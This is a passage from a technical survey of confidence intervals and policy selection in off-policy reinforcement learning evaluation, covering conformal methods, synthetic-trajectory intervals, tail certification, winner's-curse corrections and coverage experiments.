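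Taufiq and colleagues (2022) applied this to single decisions. They weight each patient by the probability of the patient's outcome under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. In the earlier drug example, survival is 0.70 under the target policy and 0.55 under the clinicians', so a survivor has weight 0.70/0.55 = 1.27 and a patient who died has weight 0.30/0.45 = 0.67. These weights vary much less than the importance weights of 4 and 0.25, because each is the average importance weight of patients with that outcome. But the analyst needs a model of the outcome probabilities, and in simulations by Zhang and colleagues, intervals of this kind contained the outcome too rarely when that model was wrong.

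Their own method selects records instead. For each patient, the analyst draws a pseudo-action with probabilities proportional to $\pi/\pi_b$ and keeps the record if the pseudo-action matches the recorded one. In the drug example, the ratio is 4 for treating and 0.25 for not treating, so the pseudo-action is "treat" with probability 4/4.25 = 0.94. Out of 1,000 records, the analyst keeps about 188 of the 200 treated patients and 47 of the 800 untreated ones. Of those 235, 80% received the drug, as the target policy requires. Drawing the pseudo-action from the target policy would keep 160 treated and 160 untreated patients, so only half would have received the drug. After the selection, weights correct for any change it makes in the mix of patients.

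If the behaviour probabilities are known, the 90% guarantee holds at any sample size, even if the outcome model is wrong. If they are estimated, it holds only in the large-sample limit. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on an experiment that a short-video company ran to decide which users should see a pop-up recommending the search function. The number of searches per user was highly skewed, so the average was a poor measure of a typical user. Four versions of the method had coverage between 89.6% and 91.0%, against a nominal 90%.

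That test had one decision per user. With a sequence of decisions, the analyst keeps a trajectory only if every pseudo-action matches. For the softer ten-step policy used earlier, the chance of a match is one half at each step, so only one trajectory in 1,024 is kept. A finite 90% interval needs nine matching trajectories, which takes about 9,200 calibration trajectories. One extension keeps every trajectory and weights it by its chance of selection. This uses the data better, but the new patient's weight is still 1,024, so a finite interval still needs about 9,200 trajectories. In simulations with three to five decisions and 2,000 trajectories, coverage was generally close to nominal. Zhang and colleagues leave long horizons as an open problem.

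### Processes that go on for a long time

A patient with diabetes makes treatment decisions for decades, and no record contains the whole return. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, replace the missing part with a guess from a model. They first train a model of the whole distribution of returns from each state, using a method that learns its quantiles. For each recorded state, they then compute a *pseudo-return* from the next $k$ rewards and one random draw $\tilde G$ from the model:

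$$\tilde G^{(k)}(s_t) = \sum_{h=0}^{k-1}\gamma^h r_{t+h} + \gamma^k\,\tilde G(s_{t+k})$$

The scores are the distances between the pseudo-returns and the predicted values. To correct for the target policy, Gan and colleagues resample the calibration segments in proportion to a weight. This weight is the product of only $k$ action ratios and a ratio for how common the starting state is among new patients. They repeat the resampling, 50 times in their experiments, and combine the intervals.

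A larger $k$ relies more on observed rewards and less on the model, but multiplies more ratios. In the large-sample limit, they prove that coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|\hat w-w| - \sqrt{2L\gamma^k D}$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the nominal level, $L$ is the highest density of the return distribution and $D$ is the expected distance between the learned and true distributions, measured by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. For roughly normal returns with a standard deviation of 2, $L$ is about 0.2. If $D$ is 0.1, the discount is 0.8 and the weights are perfect, a nominal 90% interval has guaranteed coverage of 72% with $k=1$ and 79% with $k=5$. An analyst can't compute this bound from data, because $D$ and the error in the weights are unknown.

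Measured coverage was much better than that. In two simulated problems, with 200 or 400 trajectories of 30 steps, coverage was near 90% for every $k$ from 1 to 5, while intervals taken directly from the learned quantiles had coverage below 90%. The intervals widened as $k$ grew. Coverage was also near the nominal level on mountain car.

However, these tests were mild. In the two-state problem, the target policy changed the probability of moving between states only from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.8 to 0.7. Weighting by these probability ratios over five steps leaves an effective sample size of at least 74% of the data. With a discount factor of 0.8, rewards after 30 steps make up only about 0.1% of the total discounted weight, compared with 74% at 0.99, where the model would matter far more.

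### PERRY: intervals that use synthetic trajectories

Poor overlap has led researchers to add synthetic data. They train a generative model on the records, run the target policy in it and use the simulated trajectories alongside the real ones. An interval then has to allow for the model's errors. In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) propose one method for intervals on the value from a single starting state and another for intervals on the average value over all starting states.

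The method for one starting state $s$, called CP-Gen, applies conformal prediction to the gap between real and simulated returns:

1. Fit the generative model on half of the trajectories.
2. For each trajectory in the other half, simulate several from the same starting state under the *behaviour* policy, and record the real return minus each simulated one.
3. Weight each pair by the importance ratios of both trajectories, averaged over pairs with similar starting states and similar return differences.
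4. Take the 2.5% and 97.5% weighted quantiles of the differences.
5. Simulate the *target* policy from $s$, and add the two quantiles to its average return.

Step 3 is the main technical advance, because earlier methods were hard to apply to continuous states, where no two pairs match exactly. It also causes most of the difficulty. Each pair has ratios from two trajectories, so before averaging, the softer ten-step policy has the same overlap as a 20-step one. The averaging also needs enough neighbours within a distance $\epsilon_s$ of each starting state. The proven loss of coverage includes a term proportional to $n^{-1/2}\epsilon_s^{-3d/2}$, where $d$ is the number of state variables. Halving $\epsilon_s$ multiplies this term by 2.8 with one variable and by about a billion with 20.

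The theorem also applies to a new *difference between two random returns*, not to the value. This difference falls within the band with about 95% probability. An average can lie outside the range that contains most individual results, so this does not guarantee coverage of the value, although Mandyam and colleagues argue that it is enough because the value is itself an average. Suppose the real return from some state is 10 in 98% of cases and 0 in the rest, and the model always produces 10. The difference is zero 98% of the time, so both quantiles are zero and the interval for the value is exactly 10. The true value is 9.8, and no amount of data would move the interval. When returns vary more evenly, the interval is instead much wider than necessary for an average.

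The second method, DR-PPI, borrows from *prediction-powered inference*. That technique estimates an average from a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones, by averaging a model's predictions over the unlabelled cases and adding its average error on the labelled ones. Here simulated trajectories of the target policy provide the predictions. With a model fitted on half of the data, and the other half $D_2$ held out, the estimate is

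$$\hat J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G(\tilde\tau_i) + \frac{1}{|D_2|}\sum_{j\in D_2}\left(w_j G_j - \bar G_j\right)$$

where $\tilde\tau_i$ are simulated trajectories and $\bar G_j$ is the average simulated return from the starting state of trajectory $j$. The analyst swaps the halves, averages the two estimates and reports a normal interval. It is valid in large samples even if the model is wrong, provided the importance weights are right.

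DR-PPI's correction multiplies the whole return by the weights, whereas the usual doubly robust correction multiplies the model's errors by them. In DR-PPI, even a perfect model therefore removes only the variation between starting states. In the ten-patient drug example, every patient starts in the same state, so DR-PPI's standard deviation is 0.44, the same as for ordinary importance sampling. The usual doubly robust estimator had a standard deviation of 0.27, even with a model that ignored the drug.

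### How PERRY performed

Mandyam and colleagues used three simulators, for stock control, sepsis treatment and a running robot called HalfCheetah, and hospital records from MIMIC-IV. The table gives the widths of 95% intervals for the average in one run, and DR-PPI's coverage over repeated runs:

| Test | Reference value | Importance sampling | Doubly robust | DR-PPI | DR-PPI coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
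| Stock control | −429 | 1,930 | 2,744 | 1,918 | 48 of 50 |
| Sepsis | −0.56 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 1.19 | 48 of 50 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,976 | 282 | over 10³¹ | 282 | 24 of 25 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.746 | 1.19 | over 10²¹ | 1.19 | 49 of 50 |

DR-PPI has good coverage, but its intervals are clearly narrower than importance sampling's only for sepsis, where the ordinary doubly robust interval is almost as narrow. The enormous doubly robust intervals come from value models that failed to train. DR-PPI avoids that failure, but so does plain importance sampling.

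The experiments give stronger evidence against counting synthetic trajectories as real. Importance sampling on the combined data gave very narrow intervals, and all four missed the reference value. For sepsis, the interval ran from −0.002 to 0.006, but the true value was −0.56.

CP-Gen's coverage was 98% for stock control, 92% for sepsis and HalfCheetah, and 94% for MIMIC-IV. With 25 or 50 runs, the standard error is 3 to 4 percentage points, so none of these figures differs clearly from 95%. Its best result was on HalfCheetah, where the generative model alone estimated the value of one starting state at 1,394, while CP-Gen's interval of 1,964 to 2,004 contained the true value of 1,990. An earlier conformal method gave an interval of 1,750 to 1,940, which *PERRY* lists as containing the true value, although 1,990 is outside it.

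For MIMIC-IV, the researchers divided patients who received potassium into those given doses below 20 mEq/L and those given higher doses. They used the first group's records as the data, the second group's dosing as the target policy, and the second group's average result as that policy's true value. Taken literally, this leaves no overlap, because no one in the data received the target policy's doses. The groups probably also differed in how low their potassium was initially. If so, the second group's average is not what the first group would have achieved on higher doses. The DR-PPI interval ran from 0.29 to 1.48, so containing the reference value of 0.746 was not a demanding test.

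All these methods rely on the behaviour probabilities. In the stock-control problem, the behaviour policy chose among 11 actions with equal probability, about 0.09 each. When Mandyam and colleagues raised five of the probabilities by 0.01 and lowered five others by the same amount, coverage fell to 84% for CP-Gen and 90% for DR-PPI. With errors of 0.03, it fell to 80% for CP-Gen and 72% for DR-PPI.

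The analyst can allow for such errors in advance by assuming that each weight may be wrong by up to a factor $\Gamma$ in either direction, much as in sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding. Suppose the weighted records put 5% of returns below some threshold. In the worst case, those records deserve $\Gamma$ times their weight and the others $1/\Gamma$ times theirs, and the share becomes

$$\frac{0.05\,\Gamma}{0.05\,\Gamma + 0.95/\Gamma}$$

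which is 10.6% for $\Gamma = 1.5$. A threshold that seemed to hold for 95% of patients may then hold for only 89%, before any allowance for sampling error.

### Bounds on the whole distribution of returns

A hospital might want to know how many patients will do badly, which neither the average nor a prediction interval shows directly. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the target policy's whole return distribution. For any level $\nu$, the estimated probability of a return of $\nu$ or less is

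$$\hat F(\nu) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{G_i \le \nu\}$$

where the indicator is 1 if the return is at most $\nu$ and 0 otherwise. This is importance sampling with the indicator in place of the return, so the capped bound of Thomas and colleagues gives a confidence interval for $F(\nu)$. The analyst computes such intervals at several chosen levels and divides the permitted error among them. Since $F$ can never decrease, the intervals also limit it everywhere in between. The result is a band that contains the whole true curve with, say, 95% probability.

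In the example where 90% of patients gain ten months and 10% gain none, suppose the analyst computes 97.5% intervals at 0 and at 9.9 months, and both run from 0.07 to 0.14. For each quantity of interest, the analyst then finds the lowest and highest values that any curve inside the band can produce:

| Quantity | True value | Bounds from the band |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.0 | 8.5 to 9.3 |
| 5% quantile | 0 | 0 |
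| 20% quantile | 10 | 9.9 to 10 |
| Average of the worst 20% | 5.0 | 3.0 to 6.5 |

The last row is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a common measure of how bad the worst outcomes are. The intervals in all four rows hold simultaneously in at least 95% of datasets because they come from the same band. The analyst can therefore look at every quantity before picking the most relevant one. If the policy will run in another hospital, where the curve may differ by up to 0.05 at any level, widening the band by 0.05 on each side keeps it valid.

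Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a diabetes simulator, a recommendation problem and a grid where the agent sees only part of the state. Their bounds on the average were competitive with the specialized bound of Thomas and colleagues, and their bounds on the variance often needed a tenth of the data that an earlier specialized method did. Bounds on the variance and on CVaR took more data to narrow than bounds on the median, because variance and CVaR depend on rare returns. A bootstrap version gave much narrower bounds but has no finite-sample guarantee. Like the capped bound, the method needs known behaviour probabilities and a short horizon.

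### Certifying the tail

Some decisions depend on a single point of this curve, such as whether at least 95% of requests to a language model stay within a cost budget. The earlier comparison of bounds showed that weighting the requests over the budget requires far fewer records than weighting those within it. Bourigault and Bourigault also proved that part of this difference comes from what the analyst keeps from the log.

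Suppose a system chooses between two models with equal probability, and the operator wants to know which one exceeds the budget less often. In one log of four requests, each model has one request within the budget, and the first model has both over-budget requests. Another log is the same except that the second model has both over-budget requests. A system that stores only the weighted indicators of success records a zero for every over-budget request, whichever model handled it. The two stored records can therefore be identical, even though a different model did better in each log.

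Let $u$ be the permitted share of requests over the budget, $W$ the largest weight, $K$ the number of candidate programs, and $\gamma$ the amount by which a safe program's over-budget share lies below $u$. In a family of problems built to isolate the effect, the number of records needed is proportional to

$$\frac{W u \log(K/\delta)}{\gamma^2} \;\text{ with the full log}, \qquad \frac{W(1-u)\log(K/\delta)}{\gamma^2} \;\text{ with the success indicators alone.}$$

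At a 95% requirement, the second is 19 times the first, apart from constants. If $\gamma$ is a fixed fraction of $u$, tightening the requirement to 99% takes about 5 times as many records with the full log and 26 times as many with the indicators. Results on RouterBench, a benchmark with the answers and costs of five models on 36,481 prompts, fit this pattern. The bound on over-budget requests needed 1,900 records at 95% and 8,600 at 99%. At 99%, the bound on successes had less than a 90% chance of certifying a program even with 300,000 records.

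The data requirement rises steeply as the tail gets smaller or overlap gets worse. Bourigault and Bourigault call such limits "coverage cliffs", but the guarantee does not fail suddenly. With too few records, a valid procedure returns "inconclusive" and still certifies unsafe programs no more often than promised.

A system that reduces its log to success indicators can still recover the bound on over-budget requests exactly if it plans ahead and stores the sums of weights and squared weights both for the successes and for all requests. Subtracting the successes' sums from the totals gives the sums needed for the bound. With 3,640 RouterBench records and a 95% requirement, this bound certified a program every time, and the deployed programs had an average quality score of 0.607. The bound on successes was almost always inconclusive, which left the operator with a fallback program that scored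 0.305.

The guarantee fails if the analyst searches the same log for a program that passes without accounting for the search. In Bourigault and Bourigault's simulations, certificates issued this way were wrong about 10% of the time, against a nominal rate of 5%. Choosing the program on one part of the log and certifying it on the rest is valid, but it took 1.4 to 1.9 times as many records as a bound that accounts for the search.

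## Comparing several policies and choosing one

The risk of approving a bad policy using logged data grows with the number of policies compared. Suppose a hospital compares twenty treatment policies, each worth exactly 0.50, the same as its current policy. The estimates are unbiased, independent and normally distributed, each with a standard error of 0.05.

The largest of twenty such estimates averages 1.87 standard errors too high, so the best-looking policy's estimate averages 0.593. Its ordinary one-sided 95% lower bound averages 0.511, which is above the true value. Each policy's bound is too high in 5% of datasets, but at least one of the twenty bounds is too high in $1-0.95^{20}$ = 64% of datasets. Because the standard errors are equal, the policy with the highest estimate also has the highest bound. In 64% of datasets, the hospital would therefore switch to a policy that is no better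 than its current one.

This selection bias, often called the *winner's curse*, gets worse when some estimates are noisier than others. If ten of the policies have a standard error of 0.02 and the other ten have a standard error of 0.10, the highest estimate averages 0.65 and comes from the noisier group about 99 times in 100.

### Bounds that hold for every policy at once

A *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error probability by the number of policies. With twenty policies, each has a 99.75% lower bound 2.81 standard errors below its estimate, and the best-looking policy's bound falls to 0.453 on average. All twenty bounds are correct in at least 95% of datasets, so the hospital can look at all of them and then pick any policy.

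The data needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) gives an error bound for $N$ policies that is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(N/\delta)/n}$. With 20,000 policies instead of twenty, the Bonferroni bound lies 4.56 standard errors below the estimate, so keeping the same margin takes about 2.6 times as much data. However, each bound must fail at most once in 400,000 datasets, and neither a normal approximation nor a bootstrap with a thousand resamples is reliable that far into the tail. The capped and betting bounds on weighted returns are safer there.

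Estimates from the same records usually have correlated errors, which makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary. An analyst can instead estimate the values of all twenty policies on each bootstrap resample, record the largest error in standard-error units, and use the 95% quantile of those maxima as the multiplier. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier falls from 2.81 to about 2.36. That correlation also reduces the selection bias, and the best-looking policy's estimate averages 0.542.

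Correlation helps even more in testing whether the leading policy really beats the others. If the errors were independent, the difference between two estimates would have a standard error of 0.071. After a Bonferroni correction, a policy named in advance would need a lead of 0.20 over each of its nineteen rivals. At a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of a paired difference is 0.016, and a lead of 0.044 is enough. If the analyst names the leader only after seeing the estimates, the correction has to cover all 380 ordered pairs, and the required lead rises to about 0.06.

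The count should include every choice that could have changed the winner. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, point out that fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) and model-based estimators have their own settings to choose. An analyst who evaluates twenty policies under each of five settings and reports the best result has picked from a hundred estimates.

### Choosing on some records and testing on the rest

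The alternative is to choose a policy using one part of the data and test only that policy on the other part. The test then needs no correction for the number of policies the analyst considered. But both the choice and the test are less reliable because each uses fewer records.

The table compares these approaches on the twenty policies. In the last column, one policy is worth 0.65 and the other nineteen are still worth 0.50.

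| Procedure | All equal: hospital switches anyway | One better: hospital finds it and it passes |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64% | 83% |
| Bonferroni, all records | 5% | 57% |
| Choose on half, test on half | 5% | 41% |
| Choose on one-fifth, test on four-fifths | 5% | 28% |

Bonferroni works better here because it uses every record both to choose a policy and to estimate its value. Splitting the data is more useful when nobody can count the candidates, such as when a learning algorithm searches a continuous range of policies or an analyst has tried many ideas without keeping a list.

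### High Confidence Policy Improvement

The researchers who developed the capped bound built a complete learning procedure on this principle. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user set a minimum value $J_{\min}$ and an error rate $\delta$. The procedure returns a policy worth less than $J_{\min}$ with probability at most $\delta$:

1. **Split.** Put one-fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
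2. **Predict the test.** For any policy $\pi$ under consideration, use the training set to predict the lower bound $\hat L(\pi)$ that the larger test set would give.
3. **Choose a candidate.** Search for the policy with the highest score
$$f(\pi) = \begin{cases}\hat J_{\text{WIS}}(\pi) & \text{if } \hat L(\pi) \ge J_{\min}\\ \hat L(\pi) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$
4. **Test it once.** Compute the candidate's actual lower bound on the test set. If it is at least $J_{\min}$, return the policy. Otherwise report "no solution found".

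The score in step 3 ranks a policy that is likely to pass the test above one that looks excellent but is too uncertain to certify. With few trajectories, the search still tends to find policies that look good only on the training set. To limit this, a second version searches only mixtures of a new policy and the initial one, and chooses the mixing proportion by cross-validation. If the two are mixed equally, an action that the initial policy takes with probability 0.4 must have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 in the mixture.

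Thomas and colleagues tried the procedure with the capped bound, Student's t and a bias-corrected bootstrap. Only the capped bound gives an exact guarantee. In the mountain car results, averaged over 100 trials, the version with the capped bound never changed the policy with 50 trajectories. It found improvements with 900, or with 400 when cross-validation limited the search. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions reached an optimal policy.

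They also ran an incremental version that deploys each policy that passes and uses it to collect new data. With the bootstrap, it found improvements after as few as 50 trajectories. The permitted rate of wrongly declaring a policy safe was 5%, and the observed rate was below 0.6% on mountain car and zero in a small grid problem and a digital marketing simulator. The marketing result comes from only ten trials.

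This incremental version keeps old test data and uses it to choose later candidates, so its tests are no longer strictly independent of the choice. Thomas and colleagues accept this because the effect should be small and the larger test set helps a lot. The 5% error limit applies to each round separately, so over ten rounds the chance of accepting at least one bad policy could in principle reach 50%.

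### Fresh data do not correct a biased model

Importance sampling with known behaviour probabilities gives an unbiased estimate of the value of a policy chosen on other data. Estimates from a fitted model may be biased, and a policy that maximizes the model's predictions tends to pick actions where the model is too optimistic. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that this bias can remain even if the analyst fits a second model on separate data.

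In the paper's simplest example, the outcome rises steadily with the dose up to a peak and then falls to zero at the maximum dose. Suppose the outcome peaks at 1 when the dose is 99% of the maximum, and doses are assigned at random. A straight line through the origin fits almost perfectly, with a typical error of 0.06. Because the line keeps rising, the policy based on it gives everyone the maximum dose. The model predicts an outcome of 0.995 for this policy, but the true outcome is zero. With unlimited data, a line fitted to new records would be identical, so checking the policy with it would give the same wrong prediction.

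A more flexible model can have the same problem because it needs regularization, which here shrinks uncertain effects towards zero. In the second example, nearly all refugees in the records went to city B, and their outcomes depended on a personal characteristic but not on the city. The records don't show whether the characteristic matters everywhere or only in B, so a regularized regression splits its effect between a general term and one specific to B. The regression then predicts that people with a low value of the characteristic would do better in A. The estimated gain is about 0.2 times the size of the characteristic's effect, although the true gain is zero, and models fitted to separate samples give similar estimates.

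In a realistic simulation of refugee placement with 43 locations, no assignment could raise expected employment, yet model-based evaluation reported gains of around 60%. Earlier studies by Bansak and colleagues and by Ahani and colleagues had used such evaluations on real records and reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method can report gains this large when there is no benefit, but it doesn't show that refugee matching has no benefit. Bansak and colleagues have since estimated the gains without relying on a model.

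Researchers commonly evaluate a policy with the same model they used to choose it. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that learned a policy from data and reported its improvement, and 53 evaluated it with a model. Of those, 35 used the same model for both steps. Nine gave confidence intervals, none of which accounted for the optimization.

A doubly robust estimate on held-out records avoids this bias when the behaviour probabilities are known. Poor overlap may make its interval too wide to justify choosing any policy, but that is still better than reporting a nonexistent gain with a narrow interval.

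### Policies that are easier to test

A hospital can also choose a policy partly for how precisely its records can test it. To compare a policy with the behaviour policy when each patient has one decision, the analyst can estimate the improvement directly:

$$\hat\Delta = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (w_i - 1)\,r_i$$

The paired difference is the importance-sampling estimate minus the plain average on the same patients. If the new policy changes nothing for a patient, that patient has a weight of 1 and contributes zero to the difference, so noise in their outcome doesn't affect it.

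Suppose doctors treat a random half of 1,000 patients. Treatment raises survival from 0.40 to 0.60 among younger patients, who make up half the total, and from 0.49 to 0.51 among older ones. The hospital considers two changes:

| Policy | Expected gain | Standard error | Chance of passing a one-sided 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.055 | 0.022 | 79% |
| Treat all younger patients, leave the rest as now | 0.050 | 0.016 | 94% |

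The narrower policy gives up a tenth of the gain but is much easier to confirm. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) derives the full set of best trade-offs between the expected gain and its expected *z-score*, the gain divided by its standard error. The paper's algorithm predicts both from training data and doesn't use the test-set outcomes until the final test.

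Policies chosen for a high z-score (the expected gain divided by its standard error) change treatment probabilities most where the expected benefit is large and outcomes vary little. Moving every patient's probabilities the same fraction of the way back to current practice would not raise the z-score, because it shrinks the gain and the standard error by the same factor. For the policy with the highest expected gain, adding patients does not always raise the z-score, because the new patients may add more noise than benefit.

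### Every starting state at once

The same multiple-comparison problem arises with a single policy if the analyst looks at many kinds of patients. Suppose a hospital computes a 95% interval for the policy's value from each of 100 starting states. About five of the intervals will miss the true value, and these are likely to include the intervals for the patients who seem to benefit most. If the errors were independent, the intervals would need to extend 3.47 standard errors on each side, instead of 1.96, for all 100 to contain their true values with 95% probability.

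With continuous measurements such as blood glucose, there are infinitely many starting states, so Bonferroni doesn't work. But patients with nearly the same glucose level have nearly the same estimation error, which makes it feasible to cover all starting states together. Luo, Fan and Wu (2025), in *Simultaneous Statistical Inference for Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, construct a band that contains the value from every starting state at once, with the stated probability in large samples.

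Luo and colleagues represent the value function as a weighted sum of simple curves. *Statistical Inference of the Value Function for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had used such sums for ordinary intervals, with splines or wavelets as the curves. The number of curves grows with the dataset to reduce bias. To set the width of the band, Luo and colleagues use a *multiplier bootstrap*, which randomly reweights each record's contribution to the error instead of refitting the model.

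The band is wider than the ordinary intervals by only a logarithmic factor. It was tested in simulations and applied to OhioT1DM, a dataset on people with type 1 diabetes. A doctor can use such a band to find patients for whom the policy works well without further correcting for the search, but choosing among several policies would still require a correction.

### Choosing by the lower bound

*Pessimism* means ranking policies by a cautious estimate instead of the best guess. *Pessimistic Model Selection for Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) computes a normal confidence interval for each candidate's value and picks the candidate with the highest lower limit. In the earlier clinic example, this rule selects policy B, at 0.58 ± 0.04, over policy A, at 0.62 ± 0.20.

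In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020), which covers single decisions, choosing policies by lower bounds worked better than choosing by point estimates. On the real datasets, a doubly robust point estimate consistently led to mistakes. However, *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) shows that ranking by lower bounds isn't best for every purpose. For instance, if the hospital can briefly try three policies before choosing one, an uncertain policy with a high estimate may be worth including.

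Choosing the policy with the highest lower limit does not make that limit valid. With twenty equally good policies and ordinary two-sided 95% intervals, the highest lower limit exceeds the true value in 40% of datasets. The hospital still needs a simultaneous bound or fresh data before it reports the result.

### Ensemble disagreement as a penalty

Many offline learning algorithms apply pessimism to individual actions during training. Without it, an algorithm that picks the action with the highest predicted value will often pick one that is rare in the data and whose value the model overestimates. A common method is to train an *ensemble* of value networks from different random starting weights and lower the estimated value of actions on which they disagree.

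SAC-N, for example, trains $N$ networks and uses the lowest prediction. Upadhyay (2026) explains in *UNIQ* that if the predictions are normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest is on average $\mu - c_N\sigma$. The factor $c_N$ is 1.54 for ten networks and 2.25 for fifty. The related method EDAC also trains the networks to disagree about how the value changes with the action, which makes unfamiliar actions easier to detect.

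Suppose a common treatment is worth 0.60 and a rare one 0.50, but the networks overrate the rare one:

| Treatment | True value | Average prediction | Disagreement | Lowest of 10 | Lowest of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Rare | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The algorithm picks the rare treatment with ten networks and correctly picks the common one with fifty. Even with fifty, the rare treatment's penalized value, 0.53, is above its true value, so the penalty has improved the policy without producing a valid lower bound. Subtracting another 10 from both values would leave the policy unchanged and make both bounds valid but useless. A good policy score is therefore not evidence of interval coverage.

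Disagreement between networks is also a poor substitute for a standard error. Like an error bar across seeds, it leaves out the variation between datasets, and if the networks share a bias, their estimates can be close together and still wrong. When an algorithm applies the penalty in every update, the penalty also accumulates over time. With a discount of 0.99, subtracting 0.05 from each next state's value lowers the final values by about 5.

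### Two attempts in 2026 to calibrate or justify the penalty

UNIQ uses conformal prediction to put ensemble disagreement on a common scale. It extends implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns state values from recorded actions only. A setting $\tau$ controls how far those values lean towards the best recorded actions, and IQL uses the same $\tau$ everywhere. UNIQ lowers it in states where its networks disagree:

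1. Hold out 20% of the recorded transitions.
2. For each one, compute the error $|r + \gamma \bar V(s') - \bar V(s)|$, where $\bar V$ is the ensemble's average value.
3. Find the 90% quantile $\hat q$ of these errors, and update it regularly during training.
4. Divide the networks' standard deviation in each state by $\hat q$, and reduce $\tau$ as this ratio rises.

The conformal guarantee applies to the one-step errors in step 2. A new transition from the same data has an error of at most $\hat q$ with about 90% probability, provided the value function was not fitted to the held-out records. The guarantee does not limit how far $\bar V(s)$ is from the true value. If every value were too high by 10, the one-step errors would change by at most 0.1 at a discount of 0.99. The guarantee also doesn't extend to disagreement between networks or to states that only the new policy would visit. Upadhyay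 describes $\hat q$ as a scale factor "rather than a per-state conformal guarantee".

On nine simulated robot tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2 over three seeds. Published averages were 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC, which needs about ten times as much memory as UNIQ. These scores measure the learned policies, and Upadhyay did not test whether any interval contains a policy's true value.

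It is also unclear how much the conformal step contributes. On one hopping task, the paper compares a score of 59.3 for the full method with 16.1 without conformal scaling, but the full method used no additional ensemble penalty and the other version used a large one. When both used the large penalty, the scores were 13.7 with conformal scaling and 16.1 without. Averaged over four tasks with a single seed, the scores were 48.0 with conformal scaling and 45.2 without. Two runs with apparently identical settings scored 74.7 and 82.5 on a walking task, so a difference of three points could easily be noise.

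Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, start instead from a penalty that is a proven error bound. They consider single decisions with known behaviour probabilities, and goals such as the average reward or the average over the worst outcomes. For each policy $\pi$, they estimate the whole distribution of rewards and derive a limit $R(\pi)$ on the error at any point of the curve. They then choose the policy with the highest value of

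$$\hat\rho(\pi) - L\,R(\pi)$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the estimated goal and $L$ is the most that the goal can change per unit of error in the curve. With rewards between 0 and 1, $L$ is 1 for the average and 5 for the average of the worst 20%.

The limits hold for all policies in the class at once with probability $1-\delta$, so the chosen policy's penalized value is a valid lower bound even though it was found by searching the class. The chosen policy also falls short of the best policy, $\pi^*$, by at most $2L\,R(\pi^*)$. Only the best policy's actions therefore need to appear reasonably often in the data. Overestimating the other policies doesn't weaken this guarantee, because their penalties are large enough to offset the errors. If the behaviour policy could never have taken a policy's action for 10% of the patients, that policy's $R$ rises by 0.10.

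This guarantee requires a lot of data. With 10,000 records, two actions chosen with equal probability, and a class of policies with complexity 5 on the scale that Wan and colleagues use, their formula gives $R$ = 0.87 at 95% confidence. An error in the curve can never exceed 1. For a single policy fixed in advance, the corresponding formula gives 0.19. Reducing the uniform limit to 0.05 would take about 4.6 million records. Their main text has no experiments, so it doesn't show how loose the limits are in practice.

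Fresh records give a much tighter error bar in this setting. With another 10,000 records to test the chosen policy, an ordinary 95% lower bound on its average reward would be less than 0.02 below the estimate.

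## Designing a test of interval coverage

The proofs behind these error bars assume conditions that an analyst usually can't verify, such as a large enough dataset or an accurate value model. To test how a method performs when those conditions hold only roughly, researchers apply it to many simulated datasets for which they know the policy's true value, and count how often the intervals contain that value.

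### The experiment

1. Fix the simulator, the behaviour policy, the target policy and the number of episodes per dataset.
2. Compute the target policy's true value, the *ground truth*.
3. Run the behaviour policy with a new random seed to generate a fresh dataset.
4. Compute an interval from this dataset alone, repeating every step a real analyst would take, including choosing the model's settings and estimating the behaviour probabilities.
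5. Record both ends of the interval, the estimate, its standard error and any failure to produce an interval.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times. Then report the share of intervals that contain the truth, their typical width and the number of misses on each side.

The two kinds of miss need to be counted separately because they can offset each other. On the softer ten-step policy, for example, the 95% lower bound from Student's t failed roughly 1% of the time and the 95% upper bound roughly 9%. Together they form a nominal 90% interval with about 90% coverage, which hides the imbalance.

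The recorded standard errors help explain poor coverage. *Methods for Population Adjustment with Limited Access to Individual Patient Data* (2020), a simulation study of medical comparisons, divides the average reported standard error by the actual standard deviation of the estimates. If this ratio is 0.8 and the estimates are unbiased and normal, a 95% interval has 88% coverage, and a more accurate standard error would fix the undercoverage. If the ratio is 1 but the estimates are biased by one standard error, coverage is 83%, and the estimator needs correcting.

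Sometimes the analyst learns the target policy from the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that an interval computed on separate records then describes the value of that learned policy, not of the best possible one. Each simulated dataset produces a different policy, so the analyst has to compute the true value of the learned policy in each trial.

### Computing the ground truth

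If the simulator is known and has a finite number of states, researchers can calculate the policy's value exactly by working backwards from the last step. The survey uses this method in its simulations of a home-visiting program for families. For a version with continuous measurements, it uses numerical integration and checks the answer by simulation.

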